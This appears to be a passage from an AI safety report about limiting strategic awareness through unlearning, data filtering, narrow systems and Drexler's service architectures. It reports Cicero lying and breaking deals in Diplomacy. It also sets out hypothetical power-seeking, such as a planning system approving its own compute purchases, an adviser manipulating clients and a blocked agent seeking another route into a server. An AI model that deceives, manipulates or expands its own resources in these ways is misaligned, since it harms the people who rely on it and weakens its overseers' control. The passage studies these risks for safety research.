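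A model can learn to anticipate what other people will do from novels, histories, court reports and business plans. It can even learn some foresight from a code review in which one programmer warns another that a quick fix will cause trouble in six months. No list of technical terms would identify these texts, and models also learn much of what customers pay for from them. The forget domain and the retain domain therefore overlap heavily.

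To illustrate the drawbacks of filtering, suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 1,000 are about dangerous viruses and 200,000 contain strategic reasoning. A filter's hit rate is the share of unwanted documents it removes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other documents it removes by mistake. The virus filter can search for technical terms, so assume it has a low false-alarm rate.

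| | Virus filter | Strategy filter | Very strict strategy filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 99.95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Unwanted documents removed | 900 | 180,000 | 199,900 |
| Unwanted documents missed | 100 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Other documents removed | 9,990 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of all documents removed | 1.1% | 26% | 60% |

At the same hit rate as the virus filter, the strategy filter discards a quarter of the collection and still leaves 20,000 documents from which a model could learn strategy. To leave only 100, it has to discard almost every doubtful document, which removes more than half the collection.

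The ordinary strategy filter's correct removals cause more of the loss than its false alarms. It correctly removes 180,000 documents, more than twice as many as it removes by mistake, and most of those 180,000 are the histories and business plans that make a model useful in an office. A perfect filter would remove all 200,000 strategy documents. Better classifiers can reduce mistakes caused by confusing two subjects, but they can't prevent this loss, because the same documents teach both strategy and office work.

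The developer may not know which documents to look for either. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability may come from unknown records, so a convenient set of examples can miss some of the text that produced it.

### Removing programming from a trained model

Unlearning avoids part of this problem because it starts from examples of the skill, so no one has to trace where the model learned it. Researchers have tried it on programming, which has much in common with other kinds of reasoning.

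Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, removed programming from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They searched for prompts that made the model write varied, working Python, and collected 1,009 of its answers. They trained a small add-on to the model's weights on those answers, then subtracted it, which moved the weights away from programming. Since this also damages other skills, they trained a second add-on on school mathematics and added it, then subtracted another one for programming. The table compares the result with other methods, including RMU, the unlearning method from the biology experiments. The scores are percentages:

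| Method | Programming (MBPP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| RMU | 20.6 | 74.6 |
| Ext-Sub, an earlier subtraction method | 6.6 | 55.3 |
| One subtraction, using outside examples | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| Xie and colleagues' full method | 0.3 | 65.1 |

Xie and colleagues describe this as precise forgetting that doesn't sacrifice unrelated skills. That seems overstated, because the model lost nine points on a mathematics test even though they had trained it on practice problems for that test. Every method that nearly eliminated programming damaged mathematics. RMU didn't, but its model still solved a fifth of the programming problems. Reducing a skill may therefore harm other skills much less than eliminating it, which would be good news if the skill is dangerous only at a high level, although RMU is also easy to undo.

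The same team removed a narrower skill, the ability to pick out people's names in a text, with less lasting damage to other skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score for names fell from 0.54 to 0.14, while its scores for organisations, concepts, places and dates ended close to where they started or above it. The first subtraction had lowered those four scores too, with dates falling from 0.72 to 0.47, but further training on the four categories repaired the damage. A developer can make such repairs only for skills that it thinks to test and has data for, and a very large number of skills depend on planning.

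A score near zero also doesn't show what the model has lost. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) raises this question about its own method, selective pruning, which removes the neurons that matter most for the unwanted skill. A pruned model that scores near zero on programming tests may have lost its knowledge of programming, or only its ability to handle questions in the format of the tests.

Pruning can also fail badly. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found that it could remove mathematics while preserving programming, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing as little as 0.01 percent of their neurons. They suspect the two skills share neurons, and in a smaller model they found neurons that responded to both programming keywords and numbers.

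Li and colleagues' own best method blocks a skill without changing the model's neurons. It records the model's internal activity on questions that call for the unwanted skill, and finds the usual range of each neuron's activity. When a new question produces activity within those ranges, the model stops and replies that the query is not valid. For most of the skills tested, this reduced performance on the unwanted skill by over 80 percent, and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10 percent.

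Although this method is described as unlearning, it withholds the skill without removing it, and anyone with the weights could delete the check. It works because the model represents mathematics and programming questions differently. In the last layer of one Llama model, a box with sides 15 to 20 standard deviations long contained all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. Requests that call for strategy probably don't cluster like this. A product launch, a chess problem and a difficult email to a supplier have little in common on the surface, and a box large enough to hold all three would block a lot of ordinary work.

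### Making the removal last

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why unlearned skills come back so quickly. They trained small models in two settings. In the first, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and aimed to remove the Korean. In the second, they trained a model on arithmetic and ordinary English text, and aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each setting, they also trained a clean model on data that excluded the unwanted skill.

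They then trained the full model to match the clean model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on the unwanted skill for 500 steps, the full model recovered it much faster. But a new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, recovered it about as slowly as the clean model. The skill had evidently remained in the full model's weights after it disappeared from the model's behaviour.

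This suggests a way to make removal last. A developer first suppresses the skill with ordinary unlearning, then trains a new model to copy the suppressed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't pick up the hidden skill. In the arithmetic setting, the best suppressed model got 80 percent of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3 percent of multiplication and division problems. Its distilled copy was far more resistant to retraining than the suppressed model.

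Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the model. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest, the method resisted retraining as well as perfect data filtering, used 60 to 80 percent as much compute, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

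The method did less well on a more realistic task, removing weapons-related knowledge of biology and hacking from a model with 2 billion weights. It still slowed retraining, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much data as the original training.

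The arithmetic result is encouraging because the researchers could remove multiplication and keep addition, even though the two are closely related. It also gives reason for caution, because repeated addition is a way to multiply. These tiny models evidently didn't learn to use it, but a more capable one might. Planning could return in a similar way from skills a programmer needs, such as predicting what a change will do and comparing it with the alternatives.

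Distillation also doesn't help a developer identify what to remove. This is easy with English and Korean, which come in separate documents, and with multiplication and addition problems, which are easy to tell apart. To remove strategic skill by this method, a developer would first need to suppress the skill in a model while keeping the model useful. If that model still wrote good business plans, a model distilled from it would learn to write them too, along with the foresight they require.

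### Forgetting a plan and forgetting how to plan

An agent's plans show up in its actions, so unlearning sequences of actions might remove planning. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) developed a method for making agents forget such sequences, which they call trajectories. They worked with household chores in a text simulation and shopping in a simulated online store. Their motivating case is an agent that has learned from a poisoned example to run a microwave during an unrelated chore. Running a microwave is harmless in itself, so they try to make the agent forget the whole sequence while keeping its ability to run a microwave.

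Shi and Wang modify the kind of reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts at the same task. They add the unwanted sequence to the group and give it a reward slightly below the worst real attempt. Suppose four real attempts each earn 10 and the unwanted sequence gets 9.9. The usual calculation would give each real attempt an advantage of +0.5 and the unwanted sequence −2.0, so training would reinforce all four real attempts even though none was better than the others. Shi and Wang instead calculate the average from the real attempts only and cap the penalty, so the real attempts get 0 and the unwanted sequence gets −0.1.

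They tested this on 650 cleaning chores, such as washing an apple and putting it on a side table. The agent repeated the unwanted sequence exactly in 33.9 percent of attempts before unlearning and 1.4 percent afterwards. It completed 91.5 percent of the chores before unlearning and 88.4 percent afterwards, while its success rate on other chores rose slightly.

The method therefore removes particular plans and leaves the ability to plan intact. Shi and Wang designed it this way because they count unlearning as successful only if the agent can still do the task. The new plans can be similar to the old ones. In two of their sample runs, an agent has to put an alarm clock on a desk. In one it goes straight to the dresser where the clock is, and in the other it looks in an empty drawer first.

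Unlearning can even make an agent more capable. For 55 of the cleaning chores, the sequence the agent had to forget was a failed attempt. After unlearning, its success rate on those chores rose from zero to 40 percent, because it stopped repeating its mistake and tried something else. If a developer used this method to block an agent's attempts to access a server, the agent might look for another way in.

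Negative preference optimisation, one of the methods that Shi and Wang compared with their own, came closer to removing a skill. It lowers the probability of the unwanted actions step by step. Success on cleaning chores fell from 91.5 to 1.2 percent, while success on other chores fell only from 87.3 to 85.6 percent. This was a failure for their purposes, because they wanted the agent to keep cleaning.

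Even here, planning seems to have survived. Heating an egg and putting it on a table takes nearly the same plan as washing an apple and putting it there, and the agent's success at heating chores rose slightly, from 91.1 to 93.3 percent. The agent had apparently lost its response to one kind of request. It might also regain that response easily, but Shi and Wang leave attempts to recover forgotten sequences to future work.

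None of these experiments involved trying to remove general planning, deception, or the ability to predict what other people will do. According to *Dissecting Language Models*, pruning works only when a dataset neatly captures the capability, and the same is probably true of the other unlearning methods. A direct test could start with an agent that is good at both managing a software project and gaining control of resources in a strategy game. Researchers would try to remove the second ability, then measure both abilities before and after retraining. If project management got much worse whenever strategic play did, this would be strong evidence that the two can't be separated, at least by that method.

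### Leaving out text about AI

A developer could instead remove something narrower than strategic skill, such as a model's knowledge of AI systems and the people who oversee them, because an AI can hardly plan to get around overseers it doesn't know it has.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on 550 billion tokens with and without text about AI, which the researchers filtered out using a list of blocked terms. On one set of questions drawn from textbooks, the unfiltered model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and the filtered model 22 percent. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering did.

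These figures measure what the models are inclined to do, so they are better evidence about motives than about ability. A model that chooses a misaligned answer less often may do just as well on Carlsmith's test of strategic awareness, which is whether it can say what it could do with more computing power.

It would also be hard to keep a model ignorant once it is in use. It often learns from its instructions that it is an AI. An agent that repairs software or answers email will come across access rules, activity logs and messages from the people in charge of it. Even if it had never read about AI, it would have read about employees and their managers, prisoners and their guards, and companies and their auditors, and it might easily apply that knowledge to itself.

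### Working out what the developer left out

Carlsmith makes the more general point that a sophisticated system may infer strategic information from other sources. Models made similar inferences in two experiments, where they worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and which fictional chatbot had written a text. The chatbot result is more relevant here because an AI might combine similar clues to work out which system it is and how its developer treats it. But the researchers had trained the models on the clues they needed, so neither experiment shows that models can reconstruct everything a careful developer leaves out.

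Strategic facts should be easier to infer than facts about viruses. A measurement of how a particular mutation affects a virus may appear in only one paper, and a filter that catches 90 percent of the relevant documents has a 10 percent chance of missing it. But any one of 50 documents might be enough to reveal that an AI with money can rent more computers. If the filter catches each with the same 90 percent probability, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent. There are probably far more than 50 such documents, and a model trained on basic information about money and computers may be able to infer the fact without any of them.

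A model can also get the information after training. *UnUnlearning* argues that even perfect unlearning doesn't stop a model from doing what its developer wanted to prevent, because the model can learn from its prompt. So developers would still have to filter the model's inputs and outputs while people are using it.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent may find forgotten information in its stored memories as well as through a search tool. They propose a strict standard, under which an agent has forgotten something only if no permitted combination of prompts, memories and tools lets the agent recover it. Any agent with access to a library of business books would fail that standard for most strategic knowledge.

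An agent needs some skill to apply information from a prompt or a book to its own situation. If a developer removes the agent's strategic knowledge but leaves this skill, the agent can read about whatever it lacks. Removing the skill as well would make the reading much less useful to the agent, but it would also make the agent much less useful to a customer who gives it a market report and asks for a plan to launch a product.

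## Narrow systems that surpass humans

A system built for a single task may never learn strategic skill, which is difficult to remove from a general model because the model learned it along with so much else. Several single-task systems already do valuable work better than people or older software, although they have no representation of money, institutions or their own situation. Some useful AI therefore needs no strategic awareness. It is less clear how much of the economy such systems could serve, or whether general models will overtake them.

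### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment often took a year or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 estimates the positions of the atoms from the sequence of amino acids. It doesn't plan in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't choose its output for the effects that output will have. Like the protein language models that developers trained without viral data, it represents only proteins, so it has no model of the biologist who reads the prediction.

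*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2025, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the system's free database of predictions for more than 200 million proteins. More than 35,000 papers cite the system. It also helped reveal the structure of the central protein in "bad" cholesterol, which researchers had sought for decades. These figures come from AlphaFold's developers, who also cite an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner.

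### Planning that ends at the edge of the board

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, plans its moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that the program has rarely tried. This search produces better move probabilities than the network's original ones, and the program uses them to choose its move.

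AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the program won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, so training pushes the estimate up. The second term is smallest when p matches π, so the network gradually learns to produce quickly what the search took longer to find. The third term keeps the weights small.

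AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of chess, and overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from selecting which continuations to examine.

AlphaZero also plays better with more time to search, so more computing power would help it win, as the argument about power-seeking implies. But AlphaZero can't plan to get more, because its search contains only board positions and legal moves, none of which represents renting a data centre. Within the game, it does capture pieces and control squares because doing so helps it win, but those pieces and squares are of no use outside the game.

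A stronger game-playing network evaluates positions more accurately, but it still evaluates only board positions. Its skill doesn't even carry over to other board games. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

The training method, however, is general. The same algorithm learned all three games, and a developer could in principle apply it to a realistic simulation of a company or a computer network, which would produce a planner with a model of money or machines. AlphaZero is safe because it models only a game and its moves affect only that game. A developer who changed either condition would have to assess the danger again.

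### Forecasting the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned system called AIFS, which learned to forecast from past weather, whereas traditional programs calculate how the atmosphere will change from the laws of physics. ECMWF trained the version that produces a range of possible forecasts on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2022, then on its own analyses from 2018 to 2024. The system predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, up to a total of 15 days.

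AIFS has been in full operation since February 2025. Its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. For rain, the improvement gives half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model but tends to underestimate their strength, a serious weakness in a system that people use to prepare for storms. An upgrade in May 2026 added forecasts of waves and snow cover, which ECMWF reports also beat the physics-based model.

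ECMWF still needs its older, physics-based model alongside AIFS. The older model uses a 9-kilometre grid, while AIFS uses a 31-kilometre one, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail. AIFS also depends on that model for much of its data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that machine-learned forecasts mostly use past and present weather conditions that ECMWF's physics-based system helped to reconstruct.

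Unlike AlphaZero, AIFS models part of the real world, and its forecasts can be worth a lot of money to farmers, shipping companies and energy traders. But its model doesn't include people, so it can't represent what anyone would do with a forecast or what a misleading one might achieve. AIFS has no means of seeking power, though the people who receive its forecasts may gain power from them.

### A specialist in strategy and negotiation

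Meta's Cicero, released in 2022, is a harder case because its narrow skill is strategy and negotiation. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero predicts what the others will do, plans its own moves and uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

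Meta had tried to train Cicero to be honest. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that this failed, and that Cicero planned deceptions in advance, broke deals and told outright lies. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend the same waters. It also gave one player the impression that it was a human with a girlfriend.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play, and analysed the messages separately from the tactics. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but it won mainly by strategy and was poor at deception and persuasion.

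The two accounts are compatible, because a player can lie often without being good at it. The dispute is more about whether Cicero meant to deceive. A planner that reconsiders its moves every turn may make a promise that fits its current plan and later find a better move. That could explain some of the broken deals, but not the promise to England, which Cicero made after agreeing to the attack. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably has a simpler explanation, since a language model trained on human players' messages will sometimes write what a human player would.

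Cicero can plan a betrayal, but only within the game Diplomacy. Its moves are orders to armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and it cannot represent a bank account or a server. It therefore lacks strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, even though it is very good at strategy. It would be difficult to limit a commercial product in this way. A company that wanted an AI to negotiate with its suppliers would have to replace the map with a model of prices, contracts and the people who sign them, and that model would include some of the things that bring power in the real world.

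### General models overtake a contest specialist

Narrow systems offer a safer way to do useful work only if buyers keep choosing them. Programming contests are a good test of this because developers have entered both general and specialised models in the same events. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, a general reasoning model, with o1-ioi, a version built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and o3, a later general model. The IOI is a contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. CodeForces is a contest website that rates its players.

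| Model | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 395.64 |

OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra reinforcement learning on programming. In the contest, the system wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem and used rules designed by people to choose up to 50 to submit. o3 had no such rules, so the researchers took about 1,000 of its solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. These passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a second program that was slow but simple, and comparing that program's answers with those of its fast solution.

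This comparison shows that the next general model can overtake a specialised one, so a company that pays for a specialised version may have to pay again each time a better general model appears. It doesn't show that specialisation is useless. The specialised o1-ioi was much better than the general model it came from, and OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than either of them.

Specialised systems have since had better results. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that a system built for the contest scored 535.4 points at IOI 2026, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The system was a general model with 550 billion weights, further trained on worked solutions to contest problems. It submitted solutions in rounds,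 using the scores from each round to improve the next, and ran on up to 760 processors.

Specialised training accounted for only a small part of that success. On the 2025 problems, with one attempt at each, it raised the large model's score from 45.5 to 50.7 percent, while GLM-5.2, a general model, scored 66.0 percent. The specialist's score rose to 59.4 percent when the researchers used GLM-5.2 to write the training solutions, so the specialist was partly learning from the general model that beat it. They didn't give GLM-5.2 the same rounds of feedback, which might have helped it do even better at the contest. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) shows that a general model can benefit from many attempts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems when the researchers used it to generate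 many solutions and selected among them.

The stronger argument for specialisation is cost. Ficek and colleagues also trained a model with 30 billion weights on contest problems, which raised its score from 21.7 to 48.5 percent, slightly above that of the untuned general model, which is 18 times as large. A buyer with one well-defined task may prefer the small specialised model even if a bigger general model would do the task better.

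### What counts as specialised

An older example is BloombergGPT, a language model for finance with 50 billion weights. Bloomberg built it in 2023 and tested it on 17 sets of financial tasks, as *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes. The model beat general models of the time. On a test of picking out company names and identifying the companies, it scored 64.8 and the best of three general models scored 58.8, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

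BloombergGPT soon lost this lead. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) found that GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, did better on most of the tasks where the two could be compared. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still credits BloombergGPT with proving that specialised models are more effective for financial tasks. That claim is too strong, because the general models BloombergGPT beat were much weaker than GPT-4.

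BloombergGPT was also less narrow than AlphaFold. Bloomberg trained it on a mixture of financial and ordinary text, and it did about as well as similar models on general language tests. The contest programming systems also began as general language models, and extra training on one subject doesn't necessarily remove a model's knowledge of people and institutions. A model described as specialised may therefore still have abilities outside its specialty.

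This makes spending figures hard to interpret. The consultancy Gartner splits spending on generative models between general models, which it calls foundation models, and specialised ones. The 2024 figures below come from Gartner (2025) and the others from Gartner (2026). The shares are calculated from these figures.

| Worldwide spending, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
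| General models | 5.4 | 11.4 | 23.4 |
| Specialised models | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Specialised share | 5% | 12% | 17% |

Buyers still spend almost five times as much on general models as on specialised ones, but the specialised share has grown quickly. Gartner attributes the demand to better performance, cost, reliability and relevance for particular uses. The spending figures are estimates, and Gartner revised those for 2025 by more than a billion dollars within a year. The specialised category also includes language models adapted to one industry, which may have most of the abilities of a general model. Spending is also a poor measure of the value of free services such as the AlphaFold database. Customers will pay for specialisation, but these figures do not measure how much they will pay for systems that lack dangerous abilities.

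### Why buyers want both

Carlsmith uses the smartphone to explain the appeal of both narrow and general AI systems. The best standalone torches and cameras are better than the ones in a phone because their designers could concentrate on one function. AI developers should also be able to concentrate on one task, and they can shape a system for it far more thoroughly than an employer can shape a worker. But people still carry a phone because one device is more convenient than several.

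General systems have other advantages too. A manufacturer would rather not buy new robots each time it redesigns a product. A single assistant that handles email, appointments and travel is easier to work with than three that have to coordinate. Employers also value people with broad skills, such as chief executives and generals, although Carlsmith notes that automation needn't copy the way people divide up work. Automated agriculture, for example, doesn't require a robot farmer. A developer could also combine many specialized systems to do a broad job, but if they coordinate well enough, the combination may itself act as a general agent.

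Narrow systems still lead at tasks where the form of the input and output is fixed, success is easy to measure, and there are either large collections of past examples or unlimited practice games. Predicting protein structures, forecasting weather and playing chess all fit this description. A general language model has no obvious advantage at these tasks, because being able to write a contract doesn't help it predict rain.

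Carlsmith points out that there may be too little data to train a specialist AI directly for jobs such as running a company or designing a railway system. Running a company also brings far more power than forecasting the weather. Specialisation therefore seems most practical for work that is already far removed from gaining power.

### When one skill is dangerous enough

Confining a system to one skill helps only if that skill is harmless. Carlsmith warns that a system highly skilled at hacking and at copying itself could spread widely. One skilled at science could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulation could change the result of an election.

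He is describing specialised systems that still plan and have strategic awareness. Without those properties, a system with the same skill wouldn't seek power, but it could still be dangerous in human hands. For example, a hypothetical program could design viruses the way AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, taking a list of desired properties and returning a genetic sequence. A terrorist could use it even if it had no model of what a government or a laboratory was.

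For a system that seeks power, manipulation and hacking are more useful than virus design. Manipulation that swings an election gives power to the winning candidate, and an AI would benefit only if it had some influence over the candidate or the candidate's policies suited it. Hacking is more direct, because the AI can use the computers it breaks into, and each one can run another copy of the AI.

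Ordinary computer worms already spread this way without any planning. Defenders can often stop a worm by repairing the flaw it exploits. A specialized AI that could find new flaws would be much harder to remove, because it could return through a different flaw after each repair. It would need to understand networks and the people defending them, but it would not need any skill at business, biology or conversation.

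## Drexler's proposal to replace general agents with many AI services

A collection of narrow AI systems can do a wider range of work than any one of them. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that such a collection could eventually do everything people want from a general AI agent. Drexler wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His colleague there, Nick Bostrom, had by contrast described a single agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people and then pursues its own goals in the world.

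Drexler calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a task for a person or another program, typically with limited time and resources. Some services are agents, such as a self-driving car, which has to plan its route and make decisions. But agents are only one of many kinds of service, and no agent has to be good at everything.

### General ability without a general agent

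In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah describes the core idea as looking at how people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. AI research and development consists of many separate technical tasks, such as designing chips and searching for better training methods. As AI improves at human tasks, it will improve at these too, so AI development can speed up enormously without any system rewriting itself.

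Drexler's favourite example of a safe but very capable service is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would only turn text in one language into text in another. AlphaFold is safe because it represents nothing but proteins, whereas the translator would know about money, institutions and computers, and would be safe only because it didn't use that knowledge to make plans. If someone connected the same knowledge to a planner, the resulting system would have much of what strategic awareness requires.

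A collection of services is limited to those that somebody has already built, so Drexler includes a service that develops new ones. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operations. One set of programs would interpret the request and ask the hospital to clarify it, others would propose designs, build the scheduler and test it, and others would monitor it in use and upgrade it. The programs that built the scheduler wouldn't need to be able to run a hospital, nor would the scheduler need to be able to build AI systems. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, given the year before the report, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in his term serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence.

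Drexler concludes that a single general agent would offer clients nothing of value that separate services could not, because no task needs every ability and meeting new demands requires only a way to add abilities. He adds that a single agent would be no simpler to build, since it would have to contain all the same functions, hidden inside one system.

Part of this argument is true by definition, since a comprehensive set of services can do anything a general agent can. Drexler accepts that a critic can still doubt whether such a set is feasible. That question is more interesting, as is whether the services would be as cheap and work as well as a general agent.

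Drexler's argument is also narrower than it first seems because, as Carlsmith points out, much of it concerns agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. The systems that worry Carlsmith need neither property. An agent with fixed weights and a limited task could still plan with strategic awareness, and Drexler expects people to want such agents.

### A company's strategy in four parts

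Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. The first predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. The second generates plans that the first predicts will do well. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

None of the four systems is an agentic planner, because none chooses its actions for their effects on the company. The predictor has a model of the business but only answers questions about it. The generator writes plans that will get a high score, but it doesn't pursue an objective by carrying them out. The third system predicts an opinion, and the fourth takes the plan as given.

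Together, however, they perform agentic planning, because they compare possible actions by their predicted results, pick the best one that passes the legal check and have it carried out. The combination is also strategically aware if the predictor represents what money, computers and influence can do for the company, and it probably must do so to predict earnings well. AlphaZero also plans through the combination of its network and search.

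Suppose the generator proposes three plans:

| Plan | Predicted gain in earnings | Passes the legal check |
|---|---:|---|
| Open a second warehouse | $4 million | Yes |
| Bribe a rival's supplier | $9 million | No |
| Let the planning system approve its own spending on computers | $6 million | Yes |

The company would adopt the third plan. No part of the system has a goal of getting more computing power, but the system as a whole would get more because doing so raises predicted earnings and breaks no law. If the designers hadn't intended this, it would count as power-seeking.

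Drexler argues that a system of services need not behave like a single agent, especially if the services compete. This is compatible with Carlsmith's example, in which the parts don't compete and the designers connected them to serve one objective. Drexler also warns that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and says more research is needed on how to avoid this.

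### What dividing the work makes possible

The division still has safety advantages. The plan passes between parts, so a manager can read it before the fourth system acts on it. She might refuse the third plan even though it is legal. In a single model, the plan might exist only as internal activity that nobody can interpret. A person could also take over the third system's job. Carlsmith sees this as a useful check, but says it may make no difference if the person's work doesn't really constrain the rest of the system.

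Drexler also suggests limiting the information each component receives. A program that writes to suppliers needs the order and the delivery date, but not the password to the company's bank account. He also suggests training each component on a narrow set of tasks and restarting it from a saved copy so that it retains nothing from earlier jobs. The drawback is that a component given only a harmless-looking piece of a plan can't detect that the plan is harmful, so somebody has to look at the whole plan.

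Separate parts can also check each other. Several generators could propose rival plans while other systems look for flaws in them, much as companies pay outsiders to attack their software. Developers can test each part by itself before connecting it to the others.

All these protections depend on how the company arranges the parts. Anyone who controls the software could remove the manager's approval step or give the email program the bank password, without any new training. Dividing the work among services makes it easier to keep a system from gaining power, but doesn't make the system incapable of gaining it.

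### Advice that gains nothing from manipulation

A planning system that only advises people might still manipulate them into accepting its advice. Drexler thinks developers can avoid this by changing what they optimise the system for. Suppose a client adopts a plan with probability a, and the plan is worth v if adopted and nothing otherwise. A system optimised for results maximises a × v, so it can score higher by manipulating the client into accepting. Optimising for results on condition that the client accepts removes this incentive, because the system then maximises v alone.

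If a plan is worth $6 million and an honest description gives it a 50 percent chance of acceptance, its expected value to the first system is $3 million. If exaggeration raises the chance to 90 percent, the expected value rises to $5.4 million, so the first system has a reason to exaggerate. The second system values the plan at $6 million either way, so it gains nothing by misleading the client. The first system might even prefer a worse plan that is easier to sell. A $4 million plan with a 95 percent chance of acceptance has an expected value of $3.8 million, more than the better plan has when described honestly.

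The distinction is sound, but a developer could easily lose it in practice by rewarding an adviser for the total profit its advice produces, which brings outcomes back into the calculation. Drexler also recognises that if developers compete for customers, the most popular adviser may be the one with the most appealing messages, not the best advice.

### Pressure to remove people

Carlsmith expects that as AI gets faster and more sophisticated, human involvement will increasingly hold these systems back, and competition will push companies to automate the human steps too. In *Book Review* (2019), his review of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander argues that someone will want to build an agent that acts on its own if it is more effective than a service that proposes plans for people to review. Alexander notes that Drexler disagrees, but says he doesn't understand why.

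Drexler argues mainly that speed matters much more for tactics than for strategy. He expects AI to control decisions in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where people are too slow. A strategy lasts for months or years, so a board of directors loses little by taking an afternoon to choose one. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to people. Where a quick response is needed, people can approve it in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy. Drexler also expects leaders to hold on to their authority.

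This is convincing for a decision such as whether to enter a new market, but less so for a strategy made up of many quick moves. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol broke its agreement on drink prices, an owner who reviewed strategy once a month would have found out too late to stop it.

Human approval can also become a formality. Drexler suggests that a leader who is short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and choose quickly by gut feeling. The leader would keep the authority to decide but would barely check the plan, and wouldn't see the options the system had left out.

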